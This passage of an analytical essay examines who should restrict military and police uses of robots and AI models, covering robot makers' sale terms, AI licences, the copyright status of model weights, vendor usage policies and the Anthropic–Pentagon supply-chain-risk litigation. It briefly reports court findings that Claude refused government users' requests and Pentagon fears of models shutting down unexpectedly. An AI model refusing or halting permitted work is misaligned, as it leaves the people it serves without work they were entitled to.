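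Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute told FedScoop that if ICE agents used the robots to corner migrants, the practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, the network settings the government had chosen, and later lawsuits or public pressure, "not a vendor override". He is right that the vendor would not be a practical check during the abuse itself. Boston Dynamics would have more influence afterwards, when the agency wanted repairs or software, if the company was willing to upset its customer.

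Some protesters want Boston Dynamics to act sooner. *Robodogs*, a notice for a rally at its headquarters on 20 October, includes a demand that it terminate ICE's licence. Under the standard terms, the licence ends if a customer uses the robot in certain forbidden ways, but the company cannot end it simply because its employees or the public dislike the customer. It was much freer to refuse ICE before it supplied the robots.

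### Makers that leave the choice to customers

Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that makes four-legged robots for the military, takes nearly the opposite approach to Boston Dynamics, which will sell to a controversial agency but forbids it to arm the robot. In October 2021 a gun manufacturer displayed a rifle on one of Ghost's robots at a US Army trade show. Ghost's chief executive, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not dictate how government customers used the robots. Ghost did restrict who could buy them, selling only to the United States and allied governments. It did not sign the 2022 letter.

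Skydio moved towards Ghost's position in 2026. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that the company had made a mistake by leading people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. In remarks quoted by EFF, Bry called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban uses that seem evil to them. EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict its customers. That goes somewhat beyond what Bry said, since he was asked about the military and Skydio also sells to many police forces. But EFF's broader worry is justified, because a company can drop a voluntary restriction whenever its leaders change their minds.

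Bry's argument is stronger for armies than for police. Soldiers probably understand their own needs better than a drone company does, and a country at war may not want a supplier to decide how it can fight. Police forces also know their work, but many of the people they serve have never agreed to armed robots, and a maker's refusal may be the only restriction in a city whose council has not considered the question.

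The case of Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, shows that an internal restriction can mean little when the maker wants to sell the weapon. In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of a drone carrying a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board had no power to veto the project. Nine of the board's 12 members, including Ryan Calo, resigned, and the resignations and public backlash led Axon to pause it.

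Even a maker that keeps its promises cannot stop customers from buying from another company. Before ordering the Spots, ICE had spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor Technology that, according to Kelly, can do similar work and also deploys smoke bombs. An agency that wants a robot to release smoke or gas does not need Boston Dynamics. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at EFF, told Kelly that the public cannot rely on one company's goodwill, and compared robots to guns, which are regulated no matter who makes them. Sale terms are more useful when a robot has no close substitute. Spot's ability to climb stairs and open doors set it apart from many older police robots, but Ghost and other companies now make four-legged robots too.

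## The view that AI developers should restrict use through licences and usage policies

AI developers also write rules against harmful use. What they can do when someone breaks a rule depends largely on where the model runs.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can release such an open-weight model under a behavioural-use licence, which lets people use, change and share it but forbids certain uses. People who pass on the model, or a modified version, normally have to pass on the restrictions too. A hosted model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Customers agree to a usage policy, and the developer can cut off anyone it catches breaking it.

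A behavioural-use licence and a usage policy may contain the same ban in almost the same words. But a developer cannot switch off a model that someone has already downloaded, so enforcing the licence depends mostly on the courts.

### The case for behavioural-use licences

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued for these licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*. They worried that people could use AI in settings far from those its developers intended. Similar neural networks can look for cancer in a mammogram, recognise faces, or pick out buildings and people from an unmanned vehicle. A developer who feared misuse could hold the model back, as OpenAI did in 2019 by at first releasing only a small version of its text generator GPT-2. A licence would let developers share their work without giving up all control over it.

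Contractor and colleagues argued that ethical guidelines were too weak, because companies enforced them on themselves, and that legislation was too slow. A licence is a contract, so courts can already enforce it, and developers can fit it to a particular model. Some of their sample clauses address a model's technical weaknesses and have little to do with ethics in the usual sense. One prohibits using an object-recognition program that did poorly in bad light for law enforcement, security or surveillance. Another prohibits using a weather forecaster trained on data from the northeastern United States to forecast the weather anywhere else. Such clauses are a good argument for licences, because legislatures won't pass laws about the weaknesses of individual models.

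Several of the paper's authors belonged to the initiative that promotes these licences, but they openly acknowledged the difficulties of enforcement. Owners have to find violations and be prepared to go to court over them. The authors hoped that many disputes would never reach court, because corporate lawyers check the terms of software before their companies use it and avoid anything that could lead to a lawsuit.

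Licence restrictions probably work on a robot manufacturer or a police contractor with a legal department. They would hardly deter someone who wanted to use a drug-discovery program to make a nerve agent, because that person is already planning a far worse offence than breaking a licence.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a typical clause. Developers may build on these health models, but they may not use them to "perform, promote, or facilitate dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities", or allow anyone else to. The ban extends to modified versions. This broad wording would cover a search for poisons like the one in the MegaSyn exercise, and many misuses Google has not anticipated, but it leaves room to argue over what counts as "dangerous".

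### How many models carry such a licence

The best available figures on the use of such licences are almost three years old. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had 174,163 model repositories with a stated licence in January 2024. Of these, 41,700 (24 per cent) used a licence from the RAIL ("Responsible AI Licenses") family, up from 209 in September 2022. Another 3,566 used Meta's Llama 2 licence, which also restricts use. Only Apache, a traditional open-source licence with no such restrictions, was more common, at 38.1 per cent.

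These numbers make the licences look more popular than they were. Much of the growth came from a few well-known models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from projects built on them. The developers of those projects often had to keep the original restrictions, so many of the 41,700 repositories do not reflect a new decision to limit use. The RAIL family ranked only fourth by downloads.

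McDuff and colleagues compared seven of the licences and found clauses on weapons or military use in only three: those for Llama 2, for the robotics platform GRID, and for models and data from the Allen Institute for AI. The licence for BLOOM, a large multilingual language model, had none, so putting BLOOM on an armed robot would have broken the licence only if it violated some other clause, such as the one against breaking the law. One roboticist McDuff and colleagues interviewed wanted explicit terms against harming people or property, because robots, unlike most software, can do this directly.

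### Broken conditions and broken promises

A copyright owner can generally stop other people from copying or adapting a work without permission, which a licence grants. The effect of breaking a licence depends on whether the broken term was a condition of that permission or only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. Someone who breaks a condition may be copying without permission, and so infringing copyright, while someone who breaks only a promise still has permission and can be sued only for breach of contract.

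The difference matters especially when a model has been passed on several times. A contract seldom binds later owners, as with a second-hand Spot robot, but a copyright owner can sue someone who copied the work even if that person never saw the licence.

Two American appeals court decisions show when breaking a licence term infringes copyright. *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) was about free software for model railways. Its licence required anyone who redistributed the code to credit the authors and describe any changes, and the court held that these terms were enforceable copyright conditions. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the maker of the online game World of Warcraft had forbidden players to use bots, programs that play the game automatically. The court held that players who used bots broke a promise but did not infringe copyright. Breaking a term is infringement only if the breach is connected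 to a right that copyright protects, such as the right to copy, and playing with a bot was not.

A ban on military use seems closer to the ban on bots than to a requirement to credit the authors, because it concerns what people do with the model. A developer could reply that an army usually has to retrain a model before it is much use, and that retraining creates an adapted version, which copyright does cover. That argument is reasonable for a modified model but weaker if someone runs the original unchanged. It also assumes that the developer has a copyright in the model.

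### Whether anyone owns the weights

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue that AI developers probably don't hold copyright in their models' weights or outputs, so they may have nothing to license.

Henderson and Lemley give two main reasons to doubt that copyright protects model weights. First, American copyright protects only what humans create. People choose the training data and the method, but an automated process then sets the billions of weights. In 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and said that the person writing the prompt is often not the author of the output. Henderson and Lemley think that training a model is similar. Second, copyright does not cover procedures, systems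 or methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Developers have several possible replies.

- **Weights are like compiled software.** Courts protect the ones and zeros of a computer program even though people can't read them, and anyone who downloads a model copies it whole. Henderson and Lemley answer that a machine translates those ones and zeros from code that a programmer wrote. Nobody wrote the weights in any comparable sense.
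- **The developer chose the training data.** A creative selection of material can have a copyright of its own. But developers often start with whatever they can scrape from the web and filter it automatically, which takes little creativity. Even if a court protected the collection, the developer would still have to show that the model was substantially similar to it.
- **The model has memorised works that the developer owns.** A developer could write some text, train the model to memorise it, and claim that anyone who copies the model copies the text. Authors who sue AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their work, so few companies would want to prove them right.
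- **The developer wrote the software that runs the model.** This software probably does have a copyright. But users can easily run most open-weight models with someone else's software.

The second reply seems to me the most promising in theory, at least for a model whose developer picked its training examples one by one. But it would protect the collection of examples more clearly than the model's weights.

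Spending money on training does not by itself give a developer copyright in a model, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn a copyright.

Still, the argument that copyright does not protect model weights is a prediction. The Copyright Office was writing about models' outputs, not their weights, and Henderson and Lemley say only that weights are "likely" to be unprotected. If they are right, AI developers have a weaker copyright claim than Boston Dynamics, whose programmers wrote the software that runs its robots.

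### Falling back on contract

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract. Contracts are easy to form online. Meta, for example, makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source. But other people then upload copies elsewhere, sometimes without the licence, and a person who gets a model without seeing its terms hasn't agreed to them. Henderson and Lemley found a website where anyone could use Stable Diffusion without being shown any terms.

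Federal copyright law can also override a contract that would create something like a copyright where none exists. Courts disagree about when this happens. Under an influential 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, copyright law overrides almost no contracts. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, that Google had broken its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the company was trying to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law.

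A ban on weapons would probably do better in court than Genius's terms did. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be more sympathetic to terms against harmful use than to terms against competition, because terms against harmful use concern safety or privacy, not copying. The bigger problem for a ban on weapons therefore seems to be the people who never agreed to it.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use, despite clear evidence of misuse. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to people hosting unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the requests. Developers may also want to avoid a test case because many of them trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, and a ruling that strengthened such terms could be used against them.

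Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures, not companies, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute can also give a licence force that it lacks on its own. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term protecting hidden labels on AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the labelling must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. If legislators agreed on a ban on weapons, they could require developers to enforce it in the same way.

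### The open-source objection

Many programmers object to these licences even if courts would enforce them. The Open Source Definition, which most of the software world accepts, forbids a licence to discriminate against any person, group or "field of endeavor". An open-source licence must therefore give an arms manufacturer the same rights as a hospital. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, has said that Llama 2's licence is not open source.

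An older dispute shows one reason for the open-source rule. The licence for JSON, a widely used format for exchanging data, included the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues note that this sentence breaks the rule, and that most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil. The Dallas police, for example, believed they were saving officers' lives and would surely have said they were using their robot for good.

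A narrower clause, such as one against mounting a weapon on a robot, would avoid that problem but still create practical difficulties. Developers often combine code and models from many sources. McDuff and colleagues point out that some open-source licences may not allow a developer to add use restrictions, and that a project built from several restricted parts will probably have to follow the strictest terms. Contractor and colleagues also cite research suggesting that software with more permissive licences attracts more contributors.

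Part of this objection is about the term "open source". A developer can publish a model with restrictions without calling it open source, and this doesn't make the restrictions any worse. The practical burdens are harder to dismiss, because they fall on everyone who uses the model, including the great majority who would never have harmed anyone, while a person who intends to misuse it can ignore the licence.

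### Llama and the Chinese military

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. They came from three institutions, two of them under the research arm of the People's Liberation Army, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* reports that they trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogues.

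It is not entirely clear which Llama model they used. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, names a version of Llama 2, whose licence prohibited military use. The Decoder's name for the model could also refer to the first Llama, which Meta had offered only for non-commercial research before copies leaked. Meta's position was that military use broke its terms in either case.

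The licence did not prevent any of this. Meta could detect the violation, since the researchers had described it in a published paper, but it had no practical way to undo it. The researchers had the weights, and an American company has little hope of getting a Chinese court to stop Chinese military research.

Fortune (2024) reported that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. Meta called the alleged role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI and how quickly Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. Meta had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but by December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so an army that wanted one no longer needed Meta's. Some members of Congress took the report more seriously, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited it as a reason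 for export controls.

Within days of the Reuters report, in November 2024, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama, according to RSIS. The ban on military use had failed to stop researchers linked to China's army, but had presumably held back American defence companies, whose lawyers check licences. Contractor and colleagues had predicted that companies would police themselves in this way, but did not consider what would happen if a restriction worked only on the users the developer objected to least.

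### OpenAI's rules on military use

A company that hosts its model has more control over customers, but it can also rewrite its rules at any time. OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare" until January 2024, when it dropped those words from its policy. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had also dropped its ban on developing weapons, but this was wrong or at least misleading, because the new policy still banned customers from using the models to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property.

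OpenAI said that it wanted to make the rules clearer and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, an Intercept story reposted by Reader Supported News, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf said that the new policy seemed to put legality ahead of safety. The old wording was also more practical, since it is much easier to tell whether a customer is an army than whether its work will eventually injure someone.

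By October 2025 OpenAI had added a requirement to ask first. A copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* from the third of that month bars national security or intelligence uses that the company has not reviewed and approved. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November 2026 and extends this to the police. Customers may not use the models for:

- "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons)
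- "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval"

Read literally, the second rule would have stopped the Dallas SWAT team from asking ChatGPT for ideas during the standoff unless OpenAI had already approved the department.

OpenAI's rules are less strict than they look because it can grant exceptions to particular partners. Under its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". But it does not rule out supporting offensive military operations or helping to choose targets. It also does not require a person to approve every action a system takes, as long as people have made informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the length of the operation. That appears to allow a weapon that picks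 individual targets within those limits. This is hard to reconcile with *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which rules out using OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced that agreement while Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over similar limits.

### Google's rules on military use

Google's best-known rule governed its own conduct. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, the company let the contract lapse and published AI principles. In them, it pledged not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

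Google removed that pledge on 4 February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", meant to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" (Jersey Evening Post, *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025). EPIC, an American privacy group, criticised the new language as vague enough to allow work on weapons (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to Google that its blog post about the new principles had not mentioned the change (*Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, 2025).

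The principles do not tell customers what they may do. For that, many of Google's products refer to its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which has no clause on weapons or military use. Its closest provisions are bans on terrorism, illegal activity, and generating or distributing content that facilitates "violence or the incitement of violence". Google may make exceptions "where harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". A police force seeking help to arm a robot could argue that lawful force is not the kind of violence the policy covers, and that saving officers' lives is a substantial benefit. That argument would be much harder to make under OpenAI's wording.

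Meta, OpenAI and Google loosened their rules on military work between January 2024 and February 2025. They may have had good reasons. A company that once refused all such work might sensibly decide that defending a software library is different from bombing a house. But their restrictions, like Skydio's, did not prove permanent, and a developer may waive its restrictions for the customers most likely to want weapons.

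OpenAI's own principles raise a further difficulty. The company writes that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors", and that governments acting within the rule of law should make the hard choices about force. Yet OpenAI keeps the power to refuse those governments. A government customer could reasonably ask why a lawful use should need OpenAI's approval.

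## The view that a government customer may make any lawful use

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, thinks that a company selling it an AI model should not restrict the department's lawful uses of the model. In late 2025 it told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow two uses. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was legal.

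### From the 2025 contract to the blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest history of the dispute is in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, who relied mostly on facts neither side contested.

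The Pentagon used versions of Claude made for national security work, under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 that policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of such warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that it meets the conditions for an attack, and launches the weapon.

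In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked for a contract term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", but Anthropic wanted to keep its two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every department contract for AI services.

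Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

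Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the US military from having any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes and a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, described Anthropic as a "hostile party". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

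### The Pentagon's case

Voters elect the president and Congress, but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the armed forces misuse a weapon, courts, inspectors and legislators can hold someone responsible, and voters can remove the government. They have no such power over a company that forbids a use the country turns out to need. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In its published principles, OpenAI takes a similar position on who should make the hard choices about force.

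The demand also covers only lawful uses. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and the Constitution limits surveillance of Americans, regardless of a software contract's terms. The Pentagon objected to a supplier adding its own rules to these legal limits.

Some of those rules would be hard to apply in a war. Suppose Claude ranks a list of targets and a tired officer approves each one in a few seconds. Lawyers could disagree about whether that is autonomous warfare, and the officer has no time to ask them. If several suppliers had their own definitions, soldiers would also need to know whose model they were using to know what they could do with it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If so, an urgent operation could have depended on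 reaching someone at Anthropic in time.

The Pentagon also feared that a restricted model would fail when soldiers needed it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The risk is real but smaller than the Pentagon first suggested. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that once a copy of Claude is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a later version, but the department tests each version before use and decides when to install it.

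Anthropic also trains its models to refuse some requests. The D.C. Circuit noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked. In a 2025 incident, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military user could reasonably worry about similar refusals in combat. But the contract term that the Pentagon demanded would not have changed Claude's training. The Pentagon could have dealt with the problem more directly by testing the model on realistic tasks and rejecting it if it refused too many.

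Conversely, Anthropic's two bans on the Pentagon were only promises in a contract, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The department could still fairly regard them as a burden, because its lawyers, like corporate ones, presumably take contract terms seriously.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did not claim a right to direct operations, and Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The company's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. Language models make mistakes and sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. This is more dangerous when they act without supervision, and a missile strike cannot be corrected afterwards the way an analyst can correct a wrong answer in a report.

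A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". The same kind of reason supports a licence that bars the use of a weather forecaster outside the region it was trained on.

The technical argument would fail, though, if a later model did better in realistic tests than the people it would replace. Anthropic would then need another reason to refuse. The argument also does not settle who should judge the tests. The Pentagon evaluates models itself and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does.

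Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would apply even if Claude were reliable, since a better model would make such surveillance more effective. The company argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". In a brief for the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU and the technology-policy group CDT (2026) also argued that existing law does not protect Americans from AI tools that search the immense datasets the Pentagon and other agencies collect. An agency might lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people and have enough staff to look closely at only a few of them, but it could use AI to assemble a profile of every person in those records.

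Anthropic's best answer to the Pentagon's democratic argument is that a use can be lawful either because elected lawmakers considered and approved it or because they never imagined it. In the second case, a company that defers to the law is not deferring to a decision by the voters' representatives. The Pentagon can reply that Congress should then pass a law, and that a company's conscience is a poor substitute. That is right in the long term, but it does not give the company a reason to help with the surveillance in the meantime.

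Finally, Anthropic argued as a seller, and it is hard to call its refusal a veto when the department could buy the same use elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. When Boston Dynamics withdrew from a plan to supply robots with flash-bangs, nobody accused it of seizing control of the police. "Veto" would fit better if only one or two companies made good enough models and all of them refused, but that has not happened.

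### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order. The phase-out period allowed the Pentagon to keep using Claude. According to Fox News, the US military confirmed that it had used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions.

Claude was reportedly running in Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir. Maven grew out of the drone-footage project that Google left in 2018. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

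Nobody has publicly established whether Claude played any part in that strike. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but Newsweek noted that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

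Claude's reported presence in Maven is therefore weak evidence about Minab. We cannot tell from it whether anyone used Claude to select or check the school as a target, what Claude produced if they did, or whether they relied on the result. "Over-reliance on AI" could refer to other software in the system. Amodei has an obvious interest in distancing Claude from the deaths, but it is believable that he does not know whether it was involved, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its models.

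If a person approved the strike, it probably did not break Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare, even if that person relied heavily on AI. If the reports of over-reliance are right, human approval protects civilians less than either side has publicly suggested. A contract term could require a human decision, but the supplier could not know how carefully the person made it.

### Why the courts disagreed

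Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon used two statutes. It challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The two courts ruled differently from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one.

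| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Other measures reviewed | Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
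| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. It is hard to call an American company an adversary for openly insisting on its contract terms, and Lin thought that § 3252 was about covert acts. Section 4713 applies to "any person", so the D.C. Circuit did not have to find that Anthropic was an adversary.

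The D.C. Circuit majority gave the statute's word "manipulate" a neutral definition, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association. The majority also took "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On this reading, a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the law is about "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

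Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's wording and history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. At the hearing in May, she had told Anthropic's side, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). In her dissent, she warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable would automatically count as a manipulator.

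The wording partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read a general phrase in line with the examples before it. Henderson's reading seems better to me because the majority's could cover almost every software licence, since almost all of them decline to allow some use. Boston Dynamics can disable a Spot robot that a customer turns into a weapon, which "denies" its use much more directly than anything Anthropic could do to the Pentagon. If Spot counts as information technology under the statute, which is uncertain, the majority's reading could make Boston Dynamics a supply-chain risk too because of its anti-weapon terms.

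The majority could answer that a risky contract term is not enough to justify an exclusion, because the head of an agency must also determine that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these conditions do little to limit the agency if judges defer heavily to it. Section 3252 has similar conditions, and Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's records to suggest that it had seriously considered a milder measure.

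The courts also understood the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. It said the dispute had left the department unsure that Claude would work as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with another supplier, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

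They also drew opposite conclusions from the unpredictability of AI. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. Distrust of all such models is a reason to test them carefully, but not to single out Anthropic.

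The rulings on free speech are hard to reconcile. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose partly because Anthropic had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Trump called the company a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". This is strong evidence that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, especially through the ban on all federal use. The evidence is weaker for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems, because the department was already demanding the "lawful use" term before the dispute became public. But Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until after the dispute became public, and Anthropic's own two bans had been in place for years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them dangerous.

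After both rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and out of work that contractors do for it, but contractors could still use Claude for other customers. Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she could not review the designation under § 4713. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The D.C. Circuit did not revive Trump's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors. Neither court decided whether AI is ready for autonomous weapons or whether mass surveillance would be legal.

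### What other laboratories accepted

Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) reports that the military insisted on contracting only with AI companies that would accept "any lawful use". According to Axios, other AI companies agreed to that standard. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

It is less clear how much OpenAI gave up. OpenAI says its agreement bars using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds like one of the two limits the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's limit mostly repeats what the law or Pentagon policy already requires. In that case the limit might disappear when those rules change, and the Pentagon writes some of them itself. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more.

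Amodei was harsher in a memo to his staff, dismissing the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won business that Anthropic had lost. But some employees of OpenAI and Google shared his concerns and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

These deals helped the Pentagon replace Claude. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other systems and expected to finish that month.

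### Refusing, not buying and punishing

Much of the public argument conflated three questions: whether a company may refuse a use, whether the government may then stop buying from it, and whether the government may also penalise it.

A company may generally refuse to sell its model for a particular use. Neither court held that Anthropic had to sell Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The main doubt is whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to drop its restrictions. Hegseth threatened to use the act but did not, so no court has decided the question. A company that has already supplied a model has less freedom. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that soldiers depend on. That rule addresses the fear of sabotage in the middle of an operation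 while leaving companies free to turn down a new sale.

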